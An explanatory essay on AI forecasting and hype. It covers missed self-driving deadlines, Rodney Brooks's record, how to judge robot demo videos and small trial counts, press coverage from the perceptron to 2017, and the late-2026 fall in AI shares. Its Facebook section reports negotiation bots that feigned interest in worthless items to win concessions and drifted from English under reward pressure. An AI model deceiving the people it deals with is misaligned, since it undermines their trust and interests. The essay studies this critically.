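According to SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*, Musk said in 2019 that he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robo-taxis for Tesla next year" and expected a million fully self-driving Teslas on the road by 2020. Neither forecast came true. Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat. Brooks recounts that Musk promised in October to expand it to 500 cars, then said in November that the fleet would double, to about 60.

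Accounts of Tesla's taxi service in mid-2026 conflict. NDTV reported in June that the service offered driverless rides in parts of Texas, while Brooks wrote in July that every taxi had a person on board or in a car following it.

The New York Times reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments and found 602 business goals with deadlines. According to NDTV, he met about 19% of them on time, and about 35% came late or never. Another 33% were too vague to judge or had no public result, and 13% were not yet due. Of the goals that could be judged, he met about 35% on time. His record has got worse. He met nearly three-quarters of his goals for 2015, but fewer than half of those he set in 2020. FlowingData (2026) notes that he now makes more promises, while the number he keeps each year has hardly changed in five years.

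A wider count, published in December, comes from Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies. Its database contains 239 public predictions and promises with a target year, made by researchers, entrepreneurs and governments since 1958. The study reports that about 10% came true on time, but the actual number is 13, or about 5% of 239. The 10% fits a smaller total of 124, which consists of those 13, five that came true late, 17 that came true in part and 89 that have not come true. Presumably most of the other 115 are not due yet.

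Self-driving accounts for 95 of the promises, and only six of them came true. Ford said in 2016 that it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, the company they had backed to develop the technology. General Motors promised driverless taxi fleets in several cities by 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise didn't begin charging for rides until June 2022, in one city.

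The compilers list the types of sources they used to find companies, including industry rankings, stock exchange listings and records of failed start-ups, but they give no rule for choosing the promises. People remember spectacular failures and forget modest plans that worked, so a collection like this could easily make the industry look less reliable than it is. Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about self-driving, robot taxis and Tesla's humanoid robot, so the self-driving figure partly reflects his habits. The New York Times avoided some of the selection bias by searching everything Musk had said, although it also counted goals unrelated to AI.

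The article suggests that an AI advance promised in three years may take ten or more, but the evidence for this is thin. The five late successes took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised, so a three-year promise would take about five to eleven years. The best-known late success, the 1958 prediction about chess, took 39 years instead of ten, which is outside the article's own range. For the 89 unmet promises, the time elapsed so far is a median of 3.7 times the promised period, but that figure rises every year whether or not the technology is getting closer.

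Even with these flaws, the evidence against confident dates for self-driving cars is very strong. The database, the newspaper's count and Brooks's chart overlap, but all three support this conclusion, and Waymo succeeded mostly by expanding one city at a time.

### Does a record on deployment carry over to capability?

Brooks argues that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people make bad predictions by jumping from one to another. His readers would make the same mistake if they took his good record of forecasting deployment as proof that he is right about what AI will be able to do.

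Deployment is slow for reasons that rarely go away, such as owners keeping equipment that still works and cities arguing over road space. In 1996, engineers defined IPv6, a new standard for internet addresses, because addresses under the old one were going to run out. There was no technical barrier to adopting it, yet at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category. Brooks wrote that his own methods would have led him to expect universal use by about 2010. A forecaster who allows for such delays will do well at predicting the spread of driverless taxis, but these delays do much less to slow a laboratory that is training a new model.

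Brooks's forecasts have been less accurate for capabilities that need no body. In 2018 he wrote that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical skill, with "no real intellectual ideas yet on how to get to 5%". He admitted making up the percentages. The paper that led to today's language models had come out six months earlier. He also expected "point solutions", each good at one thing, "for a long, long time to come", but a single model can now do many things.

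His later judgements of AI had the same weakness. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022) quotes him as saying that AI was "still back in phlogiston land", meaning that it resembled chemistry before anyone understood burning. ChatGPT appeared later that year. According to Hiltzik's *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he warned in January 2024 that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", but investment has since grown enormously.

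His forecasts about what robots can do have been much more accurate. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter. In July 2026 he still knew of no such demonstration. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He has said of Bitcoin that he predicts only where he has expertise, and by that rule his forecasts about robots would deserve more weight than his forecasts about language models.

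Optimistic executives were very poor at predicting when cars would drive themselves, but Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic about 18 months of progress in AI. More cautious forecasters did worse on some capability questions, including the expert panel, most of whose members expected a much longer wait for a Millennium Prize solution. However, 18 months is a short test, so these results are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2035.

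Brooks's record therefore deserves a lot of weight in forecasting when robots will do most household and factory work, and much less in forecasting when AI will match people at work done on a computer. The two forecasts could become harder to separate if AI speeds up the engineering required for deployment. In August, a reader asked him whether generative AI was already shortening these cycles, perhaps to ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks answered that the reader was making the "this time is different mistake".

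Brooks's examples support him on cars and on computer systems that businesses have to rebuild, but ChatGPT fits his argument less well. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, yet ChatGPT had tens of millions of users within months of its release. However, a person can try a chatbot for almost nothing, while a company that reorganises its work around one has to change its habits, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

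## How do practitioners explain what AI can and cannot do?

A few questions to a chatbot reveal only a little of what it can do, and hardly anyone gets to try a humanoid robot, so most people have to judge AI by what its makers call it, by short videos and by what experts tell journalists. Practitioners have complained for fifty years that these sources mislead people, and they have worked out some ways to correct for this. Most of their advice guards against expecting too much of AI, though experts have recently also expected too little.

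### Wishful mnemonics

In April 1976, eight years before he warned of an AI winter, Drew McDermott published a paper called "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Part of it discussed mnemonics, the names programmers give to parts of a program to remind themselves what each part is for. A routine runs the same way whether its author calls it UNDERSTAND or BANANA. McDermott called a mnemonic wishful if it described what the programmer hoped the routine would do.

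In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes McDermott's remedy, which is for the programmer to rename the routine "G0034" and see whether he can still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. According to a summary by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, McDermott admitted that he had made such mistakes too. He also mocked researchers who list the faults of a program's first version and then behave as if they had written the second, which discourages anyone else from writing it.

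Some claims about what a machine can do pass the G0034 test. Lean would still have accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis if Anthropic had called its model G0034, so the claim that the model can help prove hard theorems holds under either name. The claim that it understands them is harder to test, because people disagree about what would count as understanding.

Mitchell found wishful names on tests as well as on programs. One widely used benchmark was called the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs beat the human scores on tests like this, newspapers ran headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". She thought the tests covered only a narrow part of each skill, and that a program could do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

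Brooks (2017) made a related complaint about what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have many meanings. For people, learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune or learning their way around a city. But when they hear that a machine has "learned" something, they imagine it learning as a person would. Brooks listed 22 such verbs, including "see", "plan" and "write", and said machines were totally unlike people in all of them. That claim is much harder to defend for "write" now than it was in 2017.

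"AI" may be an especially overloaded word because it refers to many different kinds of systems. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI chapter that Brooks chaired, compares it to the word "vehicle", an analogy from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If "vehicle" were the only word for bicycles, container ships and rockets, almost anything people said about vehicles would be false of most of them. Similarly, someone who says that AI can't fold laundry and someone who says that AI can prove theorems may both be right about different systems.

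*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends describing the particular abilities a system has demonstrated. It also discusses researchers who compare large models to libraries and markets instead of minds. Such comparisons discourage people from thinking of a model as a person, but they can also mislead, because large models can do things that libraries cannot, such as write proofs.

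### Performance and competence

Brooks distinguishes performance, or how well someone does a particular task, from competence, a more general ability. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, a visitor will reasonably expect the same person to know how to pay for a bus, because people who can do one can generally do the other.

Doing one task well is much weaker evidence of broader ability in a machine than in a person. In 2017, software could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who could do that would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one, but the software could not answer such questions and had no concept of a person.

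Brooks's Frisbee example is out of date because today's chatbots can answer his questions, but the distinction is still useful. A person who could solve a Millennium Prize problem could probably learn an employer's taste in video editing, but Dwarkesh Patel could not get GPT-6 to do so.

Brooks writes in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that most successful AI products have a person somewhere in the loop who "smooths the edges". An image search can put its best result fourth and still seem excellent, because the user picks it out. When judging a product, it therefore helps to know who corrects its mistakes. Remote staff may do this for a driverless taxi, and the customer often does it for a chatbot.

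A robot's appearance can also lead people to expect too much. Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot's appearance suggests what it can do, and that customers will reject a robot that does less than they were led to expect. A Roomba is a flat disk that clearly can't climb stairs or wash windows, so nobody feels cheated when it only cleans the floor. The Packbot, a military robot from the same company, has tracks like a small tank, and in 2011 it drove up rubble-covered staircases at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

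A humanoid robot's appearance leads people to expect that it can do nearly everything a person can. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* in June 2026 that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer could, but don't assume this about a robot arm making the same moves. His warning is more credible because his company sells humanoids. Fluent prose from a chatbot probably has a similar effect, since people who write well about a subject usually know something about it.

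### How to read a robot demonstration

In July 2012 the roboticist Travis Deyle proposed on the website Hizook that research videos carry on-screen labels such as "Under Teleoperation", "Scripted Motions" or "Autonomous", partly to show how the robot was controlled. In a Stanford video, a robot called PR1 did household chores that autonomous robots were still many years from managing. A person steered it throughout, but the video did not mention this.

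Some robot makers still do not say whether the robots in their videos are autonomous. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, though any such label only records what the company claims. One had partial labels, five gave no information, and the site could not check the tenth.

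Viewers of a robot video also need to know its playback speed. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got a robot called PR2 to fold towels. The robot took 20 to 25 minutes per towel, but the video ran at 50 times real speed. CNET then reported that the robot could fold 25 towels a minute, which is at least 500 times its actual rate. Even the sped-up video would have shown only about two towels folded a minute, so the reporter may have mixed up minutes per towel with towels per minute.

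A prepared setting can make a task much easier. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania flew small drones in formation using 20 cameras around the room that tracked each drone to the millimetre. The drones could not have done this outdoors by themselves. Some of Deyle's readers doubted that a label like "External Camera Localization" would help the public, and one suggested a link to a page in plain English. Deyle also wanted researchers to get credit for later advances. He thought that if drones learned to fly in formation without the cameras, the public would say it had already seen that five years ago.

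For robots that learn, the setting includes whatever they practised on. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass, anywhere, is much harder than doing a backflip on a stage. A single video can't show that a robot can pour in all those conditions.

A demo video also can't show how many times the robot failed. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and the company can publish that take. Repeated trials are better evidence, but a short series can still mislead. According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A robot with that success rate would succeed in all ten trials about once in every 27 series.

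*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true success rate of about 83%. To tell a robot that works 60% of the time from one that works 70% of the time, researchers need far more trials, about 356 of each robot. These figures assume independent trials, so 20 attempts to pick up the same cup from the same spot provide less evidence than 20 independent trials would.

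The best safeguards are in how researchers run the test. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol in which researchers define success in writing beforehand, have someone else score the attempts, and report the counts, not just a percentage. With about 100 trials, the margin of error is at most ten percentage points. DeepMind gave no such count for its robot on the Mercedes-Benz production lines.

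Robot builders at the Robotics Summit in Boston in late May 2026 described their machines more cautiously than their marketing did. *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026), an AFP story carried by TechCentral.ie, quoted Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense: "Most of the humanoids you see are being teleoperated", or they follow very specific paths and do very specific chores. AFP also reported that a person off to the side had steered Neo, which 1X launched in October 2025 as a "consumer-ready humanoid robot".

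Some of these speakers had products to defend. John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots do narrow jobs such as cleaning floors, said that robots controlled by large neural networks were "nowhere close" to the necessary safety levels, because they don't always behave the same way twice and nobody can fully see why. Xinrui Bi's comments carry more weight because they went against the marketing of Bi's employer, AgiBot. The company advertises humanoids that greet visitors and serve coffee, but Bi told AFP that there was not enough data for robots to run fully on their own at scale.

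AFP did report some progress. Builders said robot hands could now grip delicately and some sensors could recognise human skin. A fuller copy of the story, *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, also says Figure's latest humanoid can tidy a living room by itself. TechCentral.ie's version leaves this out, which makes it more sceptical than the story AFP wrote.

### Advice for talking to journalists

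Researchers who work on language have a harder problem, because their technical vocabulary borrows from words for human thought. Shomir Wilson of Pennsylvania State University offers them advice in *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025). Wilson points out that "predict" has been routine in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, since at least the 1990s. A member of the public may assume that predicting the next word requires understanding the sentence, but researchers disagree about whether that is true of a language model.

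Wilson suggests explaining what such a word means in context, or replacing it with a plainer one. Researchers who claim that a model can "reason" should describe the test it passed. They should also tolerate some loose talk, since people attribute thoughts even to lamps and umbrellas. If a journalist says that a chatbot "thinks", the researcher can point out the metaphor, agree that it comes naturally, and explain the system's limits. This approach is more practical than McDermott's remedy, because newspapers would not use a label like G0034.

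To set expectations, Wilson recommends talking about older successes that people no longer think of as AI. Language research helped create early spam filters and search engines, and it made scanned books searchable. Wilson also mentions Eliza, a 1966 conversation program, as a distant ancestor of Siri and Alexa to show how long research takes to mature.

These examples are good evidence that useful AI can be unglamorous, but they are a poor guide to how fast AI is progressing now, as the rapid spread of ChatGPT showed. Wilson argues that realistic expectations do the field little harm compared with a sudden collapse of public interest. That is right if the expectations are accurate, but they can also be too low.

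### What AAAI members wanted to do

Wilson acknowledges that one careful interview is unlikely to change what the public thinks. The AAAI therefore used its survey to ask about steps the research community could take together. Only 36% of respondents chose to answer these questions, so the results mostly reflect people who already cared about the subject.

| Proposal | Agree | Strongly agree | Total as printed |
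|---|---|---|---|
| Educate the public, press and investors about the variety of AI techniques | 45% | 42% | 87% |
| Fact-check claims about AI | 51% | 27% | 78% |
| Hold public debates and make recordings available | 46% | 28% | 74% |
| Rate the maturity of AI at several tasks every year | 42% | 19% | 61% |
| Keep a repository of predictions and check them regularly | 40% | 29% | 59% |

The repository's 40% and 29% add up to 69%, which doesn't match the reported total. If the total is wrong, the repository was more popular than the maturity ratings, but if the 40% or the 29% is wrong, it was the least popular of the five proposals.

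Another question was how the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering AI research, which presupposes that it was. Of those who answered, 74% said hype was steering research, and 4% said fewer students were interested in academic work.

Fact-checkers would be most useful for testable claims, such as whether a robot was autonomous in a video. Predictions would have to be specific enough to score. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, for example, repeats a November 2024 estimate by the research firm Gartner that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. A repository could store that estimate, but people would have to agree on how to measure hype before they could score it.

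Yearly ratings would correct pessimists as well as optimists, but robots improved so quickly in 2026 that a rating could be out of date within months. According to the chapter, professional opinion may also have no effect on what people read on social media.

### When experts understate AI

In a recent case, Ken Goldberg explained why humanoids were so far behind chatbots by saying that no robot could do a particular task with a light bulb. He may well have been right about the robots he knew, but a humanoid did the task less than a year later. Anyone who took his example as a sign of how long humanoids would stay behind was soon wrong.

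Experts can also mislead by repeating a description that used to be true. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That claim was out of date by 2026, when Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Explanations of what AI can't do need a date and the name of a model, especially because journalists and students may find them years later.

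Some arguments understate AI by setting a standard that people would also fail. Wilson discusses a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, who argued that language models built for reasoning cannot think because they suffer "a complete accuracy collapse" on complex tasks. Human accuracy also collapses on complex tasks, since few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but nobody concludes that they can't think. The models' collapse is still a limit that users should know about, and its cause may differ from that of the human one.

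A few failed attempts are weak evidence too, for the same statistical reason that ten successes are less impressive than they look. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. A 28% success rate would be useless in surgery but extremely valuable in mathematics, where a proof checker can discard the failures. After ten failures, an expert can call the system unreliable but can't conclude that it is incapable of the task.

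Brooks recognised part of this danger in the same 2017 essay. He quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is "very probably wrong", and admitted that he should probably be wary of it himself. Clarke's rule is only an adage, and plenty of confident denials have been correct. Still, "In DeepMind's July 2026 tests, a humanoid screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts" is more informative than either "robots can change light bulbs" or "robots can't", and it will still be true after someone builds a better robot.

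## Who causes AI hype?

Practitioners who think the public expects too much of AI often blame journalists, and the complaint is nearly as old as the field. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early neural network that newspapers covered in 1958. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), he wrote that the popular press had greeted it with the "sense of discretion of a pack of happy bloodhounds". Enough of what he and his sponsors said survives to compare with what reporters printed.

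### The perceptron

A perceptron had a grid of light sensors connected, mostly at random, to a layer of artificial neurons, which fed one or more output units. In training, an operator showed it a picture and forced the correct output. The neurons active at that moment grew stronger, so similar pictures would tend to produce the same output.

In July 1958 Rosenblatt presented the perceptron to reporters at the US Weather Bureau in Maryland. The Office of Naval Research, which was funding his work, sponsored the event. In *Perceptron*, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) think he probably showed a simulation on the bureau's IBM computer, since nobody had built the machine yet. The program processed about 100 squares, each on the left or right of a rectangle. It began to tell left from right after 30 or 40 examples and did so with 97% consistency.

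The next day's New York Times attributed a much larger claim to Rosenblatt, that it was possible in principle to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and would be "conscious of their existence". The article also included a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech, without making clear whose it was.

In the summer of 1958, Rosenblatt announced in his laboratory's magazine that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify things "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). Herbert Nichols of the *Christian Science Monitor* used the same words when he wrote that the perceptron could reportedly do this. Dobson and Mosteirin treat the claim as the reporter's mistake, but Nichols had evidently picked it up from Rosenblatt.

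Rosenblatt based the claim on a theorem. The first type of perceptron he studied could not form useful categories by itself and eventually gave the same answer to every input. He had a proof that a modified type, in which each neuron's strength faded over time, would sort its surroundings into meaningful classes without help. His laboratory hoped to finish a working model within a year, so newspaper readers were learning about a machine that had not been built. Rosenblatt ended his article by warning that nobody could expect practical applications in the immediate future, but little of that caution appears in the coverage that Dobson and Mosteirin quote.

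Reporters added some drama, such as a Tulsa headline about a "Frankenstein Monster", but Rosenblatt had made large promises before any reporter was involved. In April 1957 he wrote in a proposal to his employer, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, that such devices should ultimately be able to form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence. His sponsors did not always exaggerate. Rosenblatt told the *New Yorker* in December 1958 that Marshall Yovits, of the Office of Naval Research, disapproved of loose talk about mechanical brains and preferred "self-organizing system", but added, "between you and me, that's precisely what any brain is."

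Dobson and Mosteirin write that it is unclear exactly who oversold the perceptron. The documents they quote suggest that Rosenblatt made most of the boldest claims and the press amplified them. Rosenblatt himself did not blame only reporters. In 1961 he gave three reasons for other scientists' hostility, and he thought the most important was perhaps that they failed to see he was modelling the brain rather than inventing a gadget. He also admitted that his early reports lacked mathematical rigour.

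Some predictions that sounded absurd in 1958 have come true, since phones now recognise faces and translate speech. Rosenblatt was right about what neural networks could eventually do, but readers could not have known it would take more than half a century.

### The Facebook chatbots

Journalists deserve much more of the blame for a story that spread in the summer of 2017. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory taught programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each program had its own private list of what the items were worth. It first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made it fluent but too willing to compromise. It then practised against another program and was rewarded according to the value of the items it won.

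When Lewis and colleagues let both programs change during practice, the programs drifted away from human language, presumably because the reward depended on the deal and not on good English. The researchers mention this problem in a single sentence of their paper. They solved it by keeping one program fixed and training the other on the human dialogues again after every four updates from practice.

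The story became more alarming as it spread. In June, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) described the drift fairly calmly under an exciting headline. By early August, The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) was listing viral headlines such as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI". The programs' conversation was less sinister. In a sample printed in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), one of them says that "balls have zero to me" and then repeats "to me" over and over.

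The team had ended those chats because, as researcher Mike Lewis explained in comments reported by The Independent, "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", not because anyone had panicked. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017). Facebook issued no statement to calm things down, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017).

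The researchers themselves used one provocative phrase, writing in italics that their agents had "learnt to deceive", because a program sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so that it could later give it up as a concession. The phrase has the same problem as the names that Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics. A plainer description would be that the program asked for something worth nothing to it and later gave it up, because that pattern tended to earn more points. But the viral headlines were about a panic and an emergency shutdown, neither of which the researchers had described.

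The full results would also have reassured most readers. The most advanced version reached a deal in only 57% of its negotiations with people, while people bargaining with each other agreed about 80% of the time. Journalists spread the false story, but other journalists corrected it within days.

### Studies of news coverage

The perceptron and the chatbots are famous cases because their coverage was so extreme, so they are a poor guide to ordinary reporting. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to rate each one from pessimistic to optimistic. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles about AI were two to three times as common as pessimistic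 ones.

Fast and Horvitz measured attitude, not accuracy, so their result doesn't prove that the press exaggerates. A cheerful report of a real improvement in speech recognition counts as optimistic, and a wrong prediction of mass unemployment counts as pessimistic. The raters also agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

Newspaper coverage of AI seems to have mostly followed the field's fortunes, though it could still have amplified each swing. Coverage fell after the AI market collapsed in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. If newspapers had been creating the enthusiasm by themselves, they would have had little reason to lose interest just when the industry declined.

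*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a Reuters Institute study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined where AI stories came from in six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the people and organisations that journalists cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. An article about a product can be critical of it, but when companies choose the subject of most stories and supply many of the quotations, the coverage can favour them even if reporters invent nothing.

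Measuring exaggeration requires comparing the news with the research behind it. The best-known example comes from health science. In a 2014 BMJ study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers they announced and the news stories that followed. About 40% of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, and a third made stronger claims about cause and effect. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

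This does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since journalists might have exaggerated the same findings without them. Health news may also differ from AI news, because many AI announcements come from companies and have no scientific paper behind them. Still, most of the overstatement in health science was there before a journalist saw the story, as it was with the perceptron.

### What AI researchers think

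In the AAAI's 2025 survey, only 36% of respondents chose to answer the questions on hype. *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 79% of those disagreed with the statement that perceptions of AI match reality. On another question, 74% said hype was driving the directions of AI research, and 12% said theoretical research was suffering.

The question about perception did not distinguish between overestimating and underestimating AI, so a researcher who thought the public underestimated it would also have disagreed with the statement. In his chapter, Rodney Brooks takes the answers to mean that the public's view was overblown. Given their other answers, most respondents probably did mean that.

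The survey had no question about who was to blame, but the 74% figure is evidence against blaming only outsiders. Hype can steer research only if researchers, or the people who fund and hire them, let it influence which projects they choose. Scientists who move to a fashionable subject because grants are easier to get there may not exaggerate anything themselves, but they have a reason not to complain when others do. The chapter also describes hype as spreading beyond academic conferences and papers into the mainstream press and social media, which implies that academics were producing it long before the public noticed.

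### Who benefits

From the start, researchers had a financial reason to promise a lot. The historian Thomas Haigh treats artificial intelligence as a brand as well as a field of research, and the name comes from a funding request. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in 1955 when they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for the Dartmouth workshop, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in a single summer. Rosenblatt also needed sponsors, but he disliked the label. In 1961 he insisted that he was studying natural intelligence and had little interest in inventing devices for "artificial intelligence".

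Companies now have much more money at stake than any professor. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why venture capital, which funds young companies in the hope of very rapid growth, encourages large promises. These investors back firms that have no immediate profits, so they have to judge a story about the future. If a technology's uses are vague, the story can appeal to many kinds of investor, and the company can change the story after a disappointment. A new insulin has a narrow purpose, so its maker has a much harder time explaining away a failure.

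This theory fits robots and driverless cars fairly well, as 1X's "consumer-ready" humanoid and Musk's missed deadlines suggest. It is less convincing for AI companies' claims in general, since Todd found their leaders' forecasts only slightly too optimistic. A claim that raises a company's value can still be roughly true, so a reader who discounts everything a company says will sometimes be badly wrong.

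The evidence about social media is thinner. Brooks blames the "search for clicks", and the chatbot story shows how quickly a frightening headline can spread. But the press compared the perceptron to Frankenstein's monster in 1958, long before social media, and Batra used a Facebook post to correct the chatbot story. Social media has mainly changed who can reach the public directly. An executive can now make a promise to millions of people without a reporter asking for evidence first, and a robot maker can publish a video that doesn't mention the operator. Journalists have less control over hype than they had in Rosenblatt's time, so they are less likely to be its main cause now.

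Researchers and companies are therefore the most likely source of most hype. Journalists are responsible for checking it and often fail to, but the chatbot panic is unusual because journalists supplied the false part themselves.

### Are warnings of catastrophe hype?

Some critics think that frightening claims about AI are hype too. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has firsthand experience of AI hype because he co-founded Teknowledge, one of the first companies to sell expert systems. In an October 2026 interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he dismissed the fear that AI will come alive, realise that people are exploiting it and wipe out humanity as "complete and absolute nonsense". He called the public debate "a real clown show" in which groups with different interests were stirring up fear. He would rather people dealt with nearer risks such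 as cybersecurity.

Kaplan addressed a weak version of the fear, in which machines come to resent people. Many researchers who worry about catastrophe worry instead that a very capable system could do enormous damage while pursuing a badly chosen goal, even if it were not conscious. Showing that the story of the resentful machine is silly does not refute that argument.

Belsunces Gonçalves makes a more political argument about what he calls "deep hype", promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time that nobody can check now. Deep hype can attract money and attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints. In his view, talk of human extinction is part of it. If investors and executives say they are protecting humanity's future, he argues, an extreme gamble starts to look like a moral duty, and private companies seem the natural choice to steer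 the technology.

This is a plausible account of how a warning could serve a company, but it comes from a theoretical paper based on selected statements and documents. The paper doesn't show that companies that warn of catastrophe raise more money than those that don't. The idea is also hard to test, since both confident promises and admissions of uncertainty can count as deep hype. And many company leaders give dates only a few years away, which people have begun to check.

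One objection, in line with Conitzer and Russell's doubt, is that a company gains little by warning that its product may end humanity, because the warning can scare off customers and invite regulation. Rosenblatt thought the Frankenstein headlines had damaged his standing with other scientists.

But anyone who says a technology could destroy the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Strict rules could help large companies too, if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

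The timing and sources of warnings about AI suggest that they are not mainly marketing. Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles mentioning a loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, years before ChatGPT. They counted only 231 mentions in thirty years, and some were probably mistakes, because a single rater's vote was enough to count one. But the mentions still show that the fear is older than the present industry. Today's warnings also come from many of the AI researchers in the survey that Sandle reported, and from the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, whose employers profit from the work they want to be able to slow down.

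Marketing is therefore unlikely to be the main source of these warnings, although some executives may well find them useful. Those executives' motives don't show whether the danger is real, and a warning is hype only if it exaggerates the danger.

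## Is another AI winter coming?

Hype does the most damage when the people paying for a technology stop believing in it, as they did in the late 1980s. In autumn 2026 investors began to doubt AI companies again, although AI systems kept improving. Some technology shares fell about as far as they had when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. On 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel announced his much earlier date for superintelligence. The same day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the industry's finances were starting to fall apart.

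People who expect another AI winter and people who don't could both be right, because "AI winter" can mean a fall in funding or a stall in capability, and the technology kept improving through the last fall in funding. As of December 2026, another fall in funding looks quite possible. There is no sign of a stall in capability, although a long funding shortage could eventually cause one.

### The hype cycle

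Practitioners who expect a fall often cite the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995 to show how expectations of a new technology change over time. Publicity about a breakthrough pushes expectations to a peak. Early products then disappoint, and expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment". Finally, people learn what the technology is good for, and it comes into ordinary use.

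Few technologies seem to follow the whole curve. In 2016 the technology investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. He found that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies had moved through the cycle roughly as drawn, among them cloud computing and 3D printing. More than 50 appeared on the chart for only one year. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out.

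The curve is also hard to test because its vertical axis has no units and Gartner's analysts place each technology on it by judgement. Two years after they judged generative AI to be just past its peak, an AI company completed the largest stock market flotation in history.

AI's past fits the hype cycle only if one treats very different technologies as a single technology. Expert systems faded after their boom, while neural networks eventually succeeded far beyond their earlier peak. The hype cycle is a fair reminder that expectations can overshoot, but nobody can use it to predict when AI shares will fall or whether they will recover.

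### The fall in AI shares

Share prices fell sharply in the last week of October. Lang and Uberti (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* that Google's owner, Alphabet, lost 13% in a day and the chipmaker Intel lost 29%, the worst day on record for each company. Alphabet's search advertising had grown more slowly, partly because of Google's own AI answers. Intel expected weak PC sales because the AI boom had made memory chips expensive. Neither is evidence that AI doesn't work. Amazon's news fits the idea of overspending better, since its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had plunged.

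Shares in companies that build and supply data centres dropped again on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). An election and a scandal added to the fall: the Democrats, whom investors expected to be stricter with AI companies, won both chambers of Congress, and Jensen Huang temporarily lost his job as head of Nvidia.

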